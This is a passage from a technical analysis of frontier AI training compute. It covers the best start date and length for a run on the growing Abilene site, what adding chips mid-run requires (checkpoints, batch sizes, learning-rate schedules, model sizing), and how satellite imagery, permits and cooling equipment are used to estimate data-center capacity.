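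Even a precise yearly average might not describe a particular five months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds long periods of small refinements with rare large changes between them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* dates one of these changes, the better balance between model size and data, to 2022, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gain from it at 3.7x. A developer that began a long run just before that change would have lost far more than the 1.68x at stake here, and one that waited through an uneventful five months would have gained almost nothing. The developer's own researchers may have some idea which kind of period is coming, but an outsider has very little evidence about this.

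Not all of this progress is a reason to wait, because better data and post-training can also benefit a run that has already begun. If a developer can apply half of the progress (on a log scale) to a run under way, a yearly rate of 6x counts as only about 2.4x when choosing a start date, and starting in December is again better. Under the safer assumption of 2x or 3x a year, the December start has a modest advantage.

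At 3x a year, a developer would be nearly indifferent between the December run and the May run, even though one has 1.7 times the raw compute of the other. An outsider estimating FLOP therefore can't infer which total to expect just from knowing that the developer plans well.

### Errors in the dates

A capacity error that affects every building equally, such as a wrong figure for chips per building, scales all three totals without changing their ranking, but an error in the dates can reverse the ranking. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded that buildings 3 and 4 had been delayed from 1 April to late May. With the old date, the December run would have had 14% more compute. Waiting for the two buildings would also have been more attractive, since they would have opened after 98 days instead of 150. At 3x a year, a start on 1 April would have beaten the December start by 3%.

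A developer deciding in December would have faced the same uncertainty, although it would have known more about the construction schedule than an outsider. For sites that don't hold the record for capacity, Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 on capacity and six months on dates about 80% of the time. Six months is longer than the gap between the December and May openings. Abilene's dates may be more accurate, since company statements support several of them, but a forecaster should still calculate the total with each uncertain opening moved earlier and later.

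The choice of deadline matters just as much. Moving it from 10 September to 1 November gives every run 52 more days on six buildings, which adds 1.3e27 FLOP. The December run grows to 4.5e27 FLOP and the May run to 3.2e27. The December run then has only 1.4 times as much raw compute as the May run, so the May run comes out 12% ahead at 3x a year, while the December run stays 5% ahead at 2x.

### A formula for exponential growth

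When a site's future openings are unknown, a smooth growth curve can replace the staircase, and the formula applied earlier to Colossus 2 then gives the best run length. The derivation below uses the same reasoning as Sevilla and colleagues and agrees with their result in the case they both cover, but it is not Epoch's own.

Let capacity grow at a continuous rate k and reach C_T at the deadline T. At a time x before the deadline, capacity is C_T · e^(−k·x). A run of length L then has this much raw compute, in units of capacity times time:

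∫ C_T · e^(−k·x) dx = (C_T/k) · (1 − e^(−k·L)), with x running from 0 to L

If recipes improve at a continuous rate g, a run that starts L before the deadline uses a recipe that is worse than the newest one by a factor of e^(−g·L). Its effective compute is:

E(L) = (C_T/k) · e^(−g·L) · (1 − e^(−k·L))

A very short run has almost no compute and a very long one has a hopelessly old recipe, so the best length lies in between, where the derivative of E is zero:

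k · e^(−k·L) = g · (1 − e^(−k·L))

Collecting the exponential terms gives e^(k·L) = 1 + k/g, and therefore:

L = ln(1 + k/g) / k

The 2026 equation of Sevilla and colleagues gives the same answer if their rate of hardware improvement is zero and their budget growth equals k, because at constant prices a growing budget buys more of the same chips.

A site whose capacity doubles every seven months has a growth rate of k = ln(2)/(7/12) = 1.19 per year. At 3x yearly algorithmic progress, g is 1.10, and the best run lasts ln(1 + 1.19/1.10)/1.19 = 0.62 years, or 7.4 months. The run would begin when the site has g/(g + k), or 48%, of the capacity it will have at the deadline.

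In Epoch AI's data, the record across all sites doubles every seven months, but a single site can grow faster or slower. When Epoch AI randomly varied its data to test the trend, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x growth a year. Abilene grew faster than that range, doubling about every four and a half months between September 2025 and November 2026. The table gives the best run length in months for each of these growth rates.

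| Growth of capacity | Progress of 2x a year | Progress of 3x a year | Progress of 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x a year | 11.4 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| 3.3x a year (doubles in 7 months) | 10.1 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 5.1x a year | 8.9 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 6.7x a year (Abilene) | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

The rate of algorithmic progress again affects the length of the best run more than the site's growth rate does. Across the table, nearly tripling the site's growth rate shortens the best run by about a sixth to a quarter, while raising algorithmic progress from 2x to 6x cuts it roughly in half. In the seven-month case, starting too early loses less effective compute than starting too late. A twelve-month run delivers 88% of the effective compute of the ideal 7.4-month run, and a three-month run delivers 74%.

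### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that capacity rises every day, but it actually rises in steps as buildings open. A smooth curve drawn through the opening dates is therefore above the actual capacity most of the time. At Abilene, such a curve would overstate the compute available between 24 December and 10 September by 28%. Where the opening dates are known, a forecaster should add up the compute available in each period between openings and use the formula only to check the length of the run.

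It also assumes a fixed deadline, steady algorithmic progress and a recipe that can't change after the first day. It assumes that utilisation stays the same as the cluster grows and that new chips join the run without any lost time. If larger clusters are less efficient, effective capacity grows more slowly than the chip count, and the best run is somewhat longer than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out outages, but short ones make little difference. A week with both buildings offline in winter would reduce the December run's compute by about 2%.

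The most doubtful assumption is that the run uses the whole site. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* described the first two buildings as running both training and inference. If a run uses a constant share of the site, say 60%, its compute falls by 40% but the best start date doesn't change.

A fixed amount of other work has a different effect, because it takes up a larger share of a small site than of a large one. If inference at Abilene had needed a constant 100,000 H100e, the December run would have begun with 155,000 H100e and ended with 409,000, for a total of 2.3e27 FLOP instead of 3.1e27. The May run would have lost less, falling from 1.9e27 to 1.5e27 FLOP. At 3x yearly progress, waiting until May would then have been better by about 4%. If the developer had instead used the first buildings for training and the later ones mainly for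 customers, the capacity available to the run would have grown more slowly than the site, and an early start would have looked better than it does in the table.

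## Adding chips to a run in progress: what it requires and what it costs

The totals for Abilene assumed that each new building joined the run on the day it opened, with no loss of time or efficiency. In practice, the developer has to stop the run, spread it over more chips and start it again. The benefit of the extra chips then depends on the batch size, learning-rate schedule and model size, all of which the developer plans before the run begins.

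### Copies of the model

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different slice of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients (the values used to adjust each of the model's parameters) and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. A developer can therefore enlarge a run by adding more copies.

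One copy of a large model needs many chips. Each copy of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took up 128 chips during most of its pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 64 copies on 8,192 H100s for one stage of pretraining and 128 copies on 16,384 for the next. Each copy was split across its 128 chips in the same way in both stages.

Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) when it doubled the number of chips, so each copy of the model processed half as much per step. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, which Meta attributes to this smaller workload per copy. Each chip's speed dropped from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second, so twice as many chips did 1.86 times as much work per second.

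This is good evidence that a large run can double its chips partway through. It is weaker evidence that companies expand runs on unfinished sites, because Meta doesn't say when or why it made the change. The chips belonged to a 24,000-chip cluster in a single building and may all have been in place from the start.

### From checkpoint to restart

To enlarge a run, engineers first save a checkpoint, which contains the parameters, the optimizer state (running averages that the training software keeps for every parameter), the current step and learning rate, and the position in the training data. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that a checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory took up 232 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per parameter. Saving it held up training for about 24 seconds, and loading it took about a minute. At the same ratio,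 a model with two trillion parameters would need a checkpoint of about 24 terabytes.

The software then has to divide the saved state among the new set of chips, a step called resharding. In the kind of data parallelism Meta used, the copies of the model split the optimizer state and much of the other data among themselves, and chips fetch what they need shortly before using it. With twice as many copies, each chip stores a smaller part, so the old files no longer match the new layout. Foreman describes a "Universal" checkpoint format that lets a run resume on a different layout from the one it was saved on.

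Restarting takes longer on a larger cluster. Start-up times and the risk of failure both rose when Meta went to 100,000 chips, six times as many as before, according to the abstract of a talk on Llama 4 at @Scale, a series of engineering conferences. But one more stop wastes little compute. Llama 3's pretraining stopped 466 times in a 54-day period, more than eight times a day, and still spent over 90% of its time on useful training. If engineers needed a full day to bring in buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene, the hypothetical December run would lose about 0.5% of its compute.

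The more lasting drawback is that a larger run fails more often. Of Llama 3's 466 interruptions, 419 were unexpected. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would break down about every half hour, and if each recovery took ten minutes, the run would lose a third of its time. A growing run therefore needs faster recovery as well as more chips. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes one solution, continuing to train with fewer groups of chips after a local failure. Software that can drop a group and later take it back can already do much of what a growing run needs, but a growing run must also add chips it hasn't used before.

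After the restart, engineers check that the loss, the model's prediction error, continues as before. At Argonne, the team tests each update to its training software with a 50-step run and accepts it only if the results match a baseline exactly. An enlarged run usually can't match exactly, because the chips add up the gradients in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding. Engineers therefore have to judge whether the loss is still following its earlier trend. Comparing losses can catch real errors, as when Meta found several numerical problems in Llama 3 by comparing the loss between different layouts.

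### Old and new chips in one run

In a synchronous run, no group of chips can start the next step until every group has delivered its gradients. If all groups get equal slices of the batch, the slowest group determines the speed of the run. Suppose a developer adds 100,000 Blackwell chips to 100,000 H100s, and each Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. With equal slices, the Blackwell chips are idle 60% of the time, and the cluster does the work of 200,000 H100s instead of 350,000.

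The solution is to give faster chips more work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* proposes this for a run spread over sites of different sizes, with each site processing a share of each batch proportional to its computing capacity. In the example, the Blackwell chips would process 71% of each batch and finish at the same time as the H100s.

Unequal slices of work help only when engineers know in advance which chips are slower. A faulty chip can keep running at reduced speed without reporting an error. Meta found that a single one could slow down thousands of others, and built tools to find them. Faulty chips are most likely to turn up in the building that has just joined the run.

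### How large the batch can get

A developer that adds copies of the model can leave the batch unchanged, as Meta did, but only up to one copy per sequence. Llama 3's batch of 16 million tokens consisted of 2,048 sequences, so it could have occupied at most 2,048 copies, and utilisation would have fallen badly long before that. The alternative is to enlarge the batch along with the cluster.

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient because it averages over more text. While the batch is small, doubling it roughly halves the number of steps a run needs. Beyond the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate enough that the extra compute for a larger batch brings little progress.

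In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They continued training from checkpoints of two small open models, using several batch sizes for two billion tokens each, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at a batch of about 17 million tokens. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch after 168 billion and again after 503 billion. This run needed 43% fewer steps than one that used a small batch throughout, and its final loss was slightly lower. A third run, which used the largest batch from the start, ended with the highest loss of the three.

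A developer could run the same test before a new building opens, since it needs only a checkpoint and a small amount of extra training. The loss spikes briefly after any change of batch size, so Merrill and colleagues allowed two billion tokens for it to recover. At Llama 3's batch size, that would be about 125 steps.

What happens beyond the critical size is a gradual loss of efficiency. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, find that this formula, from earlier work at OpenAI, fits their experiments well:

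tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size, which they define as the size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given loss. Merrill and colleagues use a stricter definition. The table shows the formula's results for a developer that doubles its chips and its batch size together, assuming each chip works as fast as before.

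| Batch before and after, as a share of B_crit | Extra tokens needed | Speed-up from twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 9% | 1.83x |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 20% | 1.67x |
| 0.5 to 1 | 33% | 1.50x |
| 1 to 2 | 50% | 1.33x |

Compute doubles in every row, but a forecaster who counts only FLOP would miss that the model benefits much less in the last row than in the first.

Bergsma and colleagues also find that the critical size grows with the amount of training data and doesn't depend on model size. Extrapolating from their results, Epoch AI estimates that the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the data and would reach 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. By that rule, a run on 15 trillion tokens would have a critical size of about 95 million tokens.

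*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a final batch size of 15,360 sequences, or 63 million tokens, for a run of 14.8 trillion tokens. Doubling the chips and batch size would have made that run about 1.4 times as fast. Llama 3 used a much smaller batch, so the same change would have made its run nearly 1.8 times as fast. These figures are rough because the rule comes from experiments on far smaller models. Still, a developer that expects its cluster to grow has good reason to start with a batch well below the critical size.

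Both developers also increased the batch size during training. Llama 3's batch started at 4 million tokens, rose to 8 million very early and reached 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training. DeepSeek-V3's batch grew fivefold over the first 469 billion tokens, about 3% of the run. Changing the batch size partway is therefore ordinary practice, but neither developer connects it with new chips. Meta said it used smaller batches early in training for stability and larger ones later for efficiency.

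A growing site needs larger batches later in a run than DeepSeek did. Recent research suggests that this also improves training. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, at a constant learning rate, small batches did better at first but larger ones overtook them. The older formula doesn't account for this, so the table may understate the benefit of a larger batch late in such a run. In a further test, raising the batch in steps from 2 to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than keeping it at 4 million.

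Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, derived the best batch size for each step. For a run of T steps whose learning rate stays constant until step c·T and then falls in a straight line to zero, the best batch during the constant part is proportional to:

1/√((1 + c) · T − 2t)

If the final decline takes up the last fifth of the steps, the best batch size doubles about two thirds of the way through the run and triples by the start of the decline. In the December run at Abilene, the number of chips doubles after 58% of the time, close to this schedule. The formula rests on a simplified theory, but in tests on models of up to seven billion parameters, such schedules saved 6% to 15% of the compute.

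Researchers disagree about which other settings should change with the batch size. Merrill and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by √2 each time they doubled the batch size, while Zhou and colleagues changed nothing else. Bergsma and colleagues recommend adjusting weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. This gave a lower loss than adjusting the learning rate at six of the eight batch sizes they tried. When Foreman's team raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size on an 80-billion-parameter model, training broke down at step 7 instead of step 29.

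### A learning-rate schedule without a fixed end

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move in each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run so that the model can settle. With the traditional cosine schedule, the rate after a short warm-up is:

rate at step t = ½ · peak rate · (1 + cos(π·t/T))

T is the total number of steps, which the developer has to know from the start. Meta set it to 1.2 million for Llama 3 405B. On a growing site, T depends on when the next building opens. If the building opens early and the run can continue past T, the learning rate will already be near zero by then, so further steps will change the model very little. The developer can raise the rate again, but that undoes some of the settling that came from lowering it. If the developer plans for 2T steps and has to stop at T, the rate is still at half its peak.

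Stopping a cosine schedule early is the easier problem to fix. Merrill and colleagues stopped their runs after 608 billion tokens of a schedule meant for 4 trillion, then lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over another 50 billion. In the run whose batch size grew in steps, the loss on held-out web text fell from 2.80 to 2.76.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids both problems. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only at the end. The developer doesn't need to choose the end date until shortly before the decline begins. If the decline took up the last fifth of the December run at Abilene, it would start around 20 July 2026, two months after buildings 3 and 4 opened. By then the developer would know how much compute those buildings had already contributed and would have a much better idea of the total.

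According to Zhou and colleagues, this schedule has increasingly replaced the cosine, including at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Alibaba (maker of Qwen). DeepSeek-V3 combined the two, using a cosine decline for only 4.3 trillion of its 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers are unlikely to have adopted the newer schedule if it made their models much worse, so an uncertain end date is probably a minor obstacle. Forecasters can't take a flexible schedule as a sign of a growing run, because developers with fixed clusters use one too.

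### A model sized for less compute than it gets

A developer can't easily change the number of parameters once training has begun, so it has to choose the model's size before it knows how much compute the run will receive. It can estimate how much a wrong guess would raise the model's loss by using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to model size and training data.

In Meta's scaling law for Llama 3, the ideal number of training tokens grows as compute to the power of 0.53. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the ideal number of parameters grows as compute to the power of 0.47. For 3.8e25 FLOP, the law gives 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. For half that compute, it gives about 290 billion parameters. If a developer builds the smaller model and then trains it with the full 3.8e25 FLOP, the model is 72% of the ideal size and sees 38% more tokens than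 is ideal.

The effect on the loss follows from the usual form of a scaling law, with N parameters and D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Meta's exponents imply that α is 53% of the sum of α and β. If the sum is 0.6, then α is 0.32 and β is 0.28, close to the 0.34 and 0.28 of the widely used Chinchilla scaling law. For a model n times the ideal size, trained with the same compute, the removable part of the loss changes by this factor:

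0.47 · n^(−α) + 0.53 · n^β

A, B and E cancel out. With n = 0.72, the factor is about 1.005, so the removable loss is half a percent higher than it could have been. An ideally sized model would have reached the same loss with about 3% less compute. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed exponents. The waste is 2% if they add up to 0.4 and 4% if they add up to 0.8.

Sizing a model for a quarter of its eventual compute would waste about 12%, but a developer would have to badly misjudge its own construction schedule to be that far off. The delay to buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene changed the December run's total by 14%, yet sizing the model for the old date would have wasted only about 0.1%. Meta also found that the loss becomes less sensitive to model size as compute grows, so the waste may be even smaller for today's largest runs.

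In training, guessing too high does about as much harm as guessing too low. A developer would still rather guess low, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. But a smaller model needs more training data to make use of the extra compute, and good data may be scarce. The OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-4.5 said data limited their work more than compute did.

### What developers have disclosed

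In a recorded discussion among members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for the run, so OpenAI had to train across several. That required changes to how its software managed the training state.

Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary of the discussion, quotes the team as saying that they almost always launch with "a lot of unresolved issues" and make progress despite them. Failures were frequent early in the run, when the hardware was new, and became much rarer later. Engineers made changes during the run that helped more than they had expected. One speaker recalled that the estimated time to completion had shrunk from something like two years to an acceptable figure.

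The GPT-4.5 run shows that a frontier developer will start training before everything works and improve the run along the way. A forecaster's single utilisation figure may therefore be badly wrong for the first weeks of a run. The account doesn't establish that OpenAI added chips during the run, because it may have had all the clusters from the beginning.

Meta's *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes the pretraining of Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta used data parallelism between buildings and, within each building, the types of parallelism that exchange more data. Only 11.3% of network traffic crossed between buildings, although those links were slower and had less capacity. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings in the same way.

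This arrangement would suit a growing run well because a new building could join as a set of additional copies without changing the layout inside the existing buildings. Meta's paper describes how to run a job across buildings but doesn't mention adding a building partway through. Epoch AI's view that developers can add chips with some engineering effort is consistent with all these accounts, but it remains a judgement about what is possible.

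This arrangement may be less suitable for mixture-of-experts models. Many recent models use this design, in which only some parts of the model (the "experts") process each token. As the number of experts grows, data-parallel copies have more gradients to exchange, and Li, Golden and colleagues find that it can then be better to place different layers of the model in different buildings. To add a building, a developer that did this would have to divide the layers again or give the new building a complete copy of the model.

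The chips added to a growing run could come from a different site, even a distant one, which makes the run's compute harder to estimate from the outside. Epoch AI calculates that a run spread over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre network would take at most about 5% longer than one on a single site. Nvidia has tried training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. Meta tested connections with up to 500 kilometres of fibre between clusters and simulated larger networks, because it expects future runs to extend across regions.

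## Dating a site's capacity from images, permits and cooling equipment

The calculations for Abilene started from a finished capacity timeline. To build one, Epoch AI locates a site, dates each stage of construction from successive satellite images, and reads permits for what the images don't show. It then measures the cooling equipment outside each building and converts the measurements to IT power, and then to chips and H100e. Because the images don't show the chips, the H100e figure depends on all the earlier steps.

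### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually starts with company announcements, news reports, social media and other organisations' databases, and turns to satellite images once it knows roughly where to look. The New York Times, for example, reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, Epoch's researchers found a large area of freshly cleared land there on satellite images and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also came across sites belonging to Microsoft and to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

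From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch identifies data centers by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators along its sides, and a substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, uses similar signs and adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. The signs vary by country. In hot places such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors.

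According to the study, an analyst probably couldn't find large data centers from images alone, without a tip, because the buildings are too generic. Its explanation of how to interpret the images is more detailed than Epoch's, but it isn't a fully independent check on Epoch's method because its author also worked on Epoch's satellite annotations.

### Dating construction from successive images

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres per pixel, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A forecaster on a small budget can therefore follow construction on free images and buy a detailed one once the cooling equipment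 is likely to be in place.

Crews usually clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and outer walls, and then install cooling units and substations. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the floor layout, which may let an analyst estimate the number of rack rows.

Images can date a stage of construction only to a range. If a roof is missing in one image and complete in the next, the crew finished it between those two dates. Cloud cover or a lack of money for new images can widen the range. Even so, images are often better evidence than the builder's announcements.

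The study's main example is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which Khazna announced in October 2024 with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts. Khazna said work had already begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame did not near completion until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had also first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

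Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* made a similar comparison for Colossus 2, where satellite images suggested 350 megawatts of cooling capacity.

### Reading the permits

Images can show what a company has built but not much of what it plans to build next, so Epoch AI also searches local governments' online permit databases. Air-quality permits are especially useful because nearly every data center has diesel backup generators, which pollute the air when they run. The permits list the number of planned generators and how much power each can supply. Designers have often sized the generators to carry the whole site at peak load, so their combined capacity gives an estimate of the site's peak power. This estimate is less reliable for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak load.

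Gas turbines need an air permit, and the application can include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. The application for the first two buildings at Abilene, for example, includes blueprints. Building filings can give expected completion dates for work inside a building, which satellites can't see. Epoch also used a tax abatement agreement for Goodnight, another of Crusoe's data centers.

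A company's plans can change after it files them. Construction of the second phase of Fairwater, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, paused in January 2025, and Epoch took the pause as a sign that this phase would take longer than planned. A site can also have more equipment than its permits allow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. Permits can show a site's planned size, but a forecaster needs recent images to judge how much of it exists.

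### From cooling equipment to IT power

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and the cooling system has to remove that heat as fast as the chips produce it. The capacity of the cooling equipment is therefore a measure of how much power the site can use. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type and from visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. It derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The conversion to power is then:

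IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak facility-to-IT ratio

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment has to remove in addition to the heat from chips and servers. Not every overhead adds to that load, so the cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power. The second formula uses the default ratios given earlier, 1.2 or 1.4, unless Epoch has evidence for another value. Air cooling, for instance, tends to need a higher ratio than evaporative cooling.

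The first step can work well. A satellite image of a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower.

A permit document for the site gives the towers' capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

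144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model's result is within 1% of this figure, even though the method needs only the number and size of the fans.

The next step is less certain. Google is one of the largest cloud companies, so the default ratio is 1.2 and the cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2. That gives between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power. With an assumed overhead of 1.1, the building would have 191 megawatts of IT power and 230 megawatts of facility power.

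However, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building only 79 megawatts of IT power, and the page doesn't explain why this is so much lower. At a ratio of 1.2, 79 megawatts of IT power would need at most 95 megawatts of cooling, little more than three of the seven towers could provide. Some towers may be spares or serve other buildings. Google may also have installed more cooling than its current chips need. The permit confirms the towers' capacity but not the power of the computers they cool. A forecaster who had only the image and the permit could easily have overestimated this building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

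### From IT power to chips and H100e

If the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI can calculate IT power directly:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power includes each chip's share of the processors, memory and networking in its server. The IT overhead factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch based this factor on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72 rack. Epoch trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose the chip count.

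More often the calculation has to run the other way:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

Chip power is the rated power of the chip alone, and the server overhead is the whole server's power divided by the power of its AI chips. For the GB200 NVL72, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, and Epoch uses the same combined factor for servers with other companies' chips.

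The formula works well for a building at Abilene. Epoch lists the building's IT power as 103 megawatts, and a Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack has a rated power of about 1.2 kilowatts. Dividing 103 megawatts by 1.2 kilowatts and by 1.74 gives 49,300 chips, close to the 50,000 that Crusoe reported. At 2.53 H100e per chip, that is 125,000 H100e, compared with the 127,000 that Epoch lists.

When a company doesn't say which chips it uses, Epoch infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time. It assumes that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. A Google building that opened in early 2026, for example, would contain a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, TPU v6e and TPU v7. Some of the ownership estimates, such as those for xAI, come from Epoch's study of data centers, so Epoch uses only estimates independent of that study to avoid circular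 reasoning.

The opening date greatly affects the result because newer chips do more computing per watt. In Epoch's estimates for Omaha, every building has the same IT power, but the later ones have far more computing capacity. The last two columns of the table come from subtracting each total from the next and dividing by 79 megawatts.

| Omaha building | Estimated opening | IT power | Capacity added (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
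|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

If the building with the seven towers contains chips like those in building 1, it has 40,000 H100e at 79 megawatts of IT power, or 97,000 at the 191 megawatts from the simple conversion. If its chips are like those in building 3, the same two power figures give 111,000 and 268,000. One well-measured set of towers is therefore compatible with capacities that differ by a factor of almost seven. To estimate a building's computing capacity, an outsider needs to know when its chips arrived as well as how much power they draw.

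### Judging when a building is working

A building with a roof and chillers may still be empty. At Abilene, Epoch AI used images, company statements and a state filing to decide when each building opened. The evidence is better for some buildings than for others.

In late June 2025, building 1 had its chillers and looked nearly finished. OpenAI said that Oracle, which owns the chips, had begun delivering racks that month, but interior work was not due to finish until September. An image from 26 September shows building 1 with a completed exterior and many cars parked in neat rows, while building 2 next door still had trucks and construction equipment around it. Four days later, Crusoe announced that the first phase was "live". That phase includes both buildings, so the announcement didn't settle whether both were working. Epoch judged that three months was long enough to install 50,000 chips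 in building 1 and dated the building's opening to 26 September.

The images date building 2's completion only to within 111 days. It looked unfinished on 26 September 2025 and as complete as building 1 on 15 January 2026. Epoch chose 24 December because a filing with the Texas licensing department gave that day as the expected completion date for four data halls and an office. The January image shows that this plan was realistic, but not that the work was finished on that day.

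There is also some doubt about how much power the building could draw at first. Epoch estimates facility power at 147 megawatts per building, so two buildings at full load would need 294 megawatts. The first substation supplies only 200, and the larger one was still unfinished in mid-January. The gas turbines on the site may have made up the difference, or the buildings may not have run at full load that winter.

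Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from the outside on 24 March 2026, and according to a filing, building 4 was due to be ready by then. But fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, which Epoch took as a sign that buildings 3 and 4 were not yet in full use. On 22 April, Oracle posted, "In Abilene, 200MW is already operational". Two buildings have 206 megawatts of IT power, so this implied that the other two had not opened. Epoch allowed one more month and estimated an opening date of 23 May, which would also give them about the same construction time as building 1.

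The parked cars were a useful clue but weak evidence by themselves. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site. Oracle's statement is much stronger evidence because the company owns the chips and had no obvious reason to understate its progress.

No source confirms the 23 May date. The next firm evidence came on 10 September, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. Buildings 3 and 4 therefore opened sometime in the 141 days between Oracle's April post and that statement. The compute estimate for the hypothetical December run depends heavily on when they opened. The run would have had 8% more compute than calculated earlier if they opened right after the April post, and 30% less if they opened only on 10 September. The later date is unlikely because the buildings looked finished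 in March.

The opening date for buildings 5 and 6 comes from the same statement. Oracle reported a delivery that had already happened, so they opened no later than 10 September. An image from late July shows them structurally complete, with work still under way inside. Epoch had no company date for the last two buildings, so it compared building 8 with building 3. In March, building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had in September, about seven months before building 3's expected opening. Epoch therefore added seven months and arrived at early November.

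A forecaster who builds a timeline of a site's capacity should keep the range of possible dates next to each estimate. Otherwise planned, reported and extrapolated dates all look equally reliable.

### Choosing between six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI used six sources to estimate the facility power of each building at Abilene. Some were direct reports of the site's power, and others were results from Epoch's own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch chose 147 as the "most trustworthy and consistent" one.

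Epoch's figure is well below the middle of the range, so it isn't a simple average. It fits the other published figures. Eight buildings at 147 megawatts come to 1,176 megawatts, close to the 1.2 gigawatts usually given for the site, whereas 190 megawatts per building would give 1.5 gigawatts. Dividing 147 by 103 megawatts of IT power gives 1.43, close to the default ratio of 1.4.

Oracle's September 2026 statement supports the figure for IT power. It gave the capacity of the six delivered buildings as 618 megawatts, exactly six times the 103 megawatts Crusoe had reported per building. The two statements may not be independent, because both companies presumably work from the same design documents. But an owner's statement to investors about delivered capacity is among the best sources available to outsiders.

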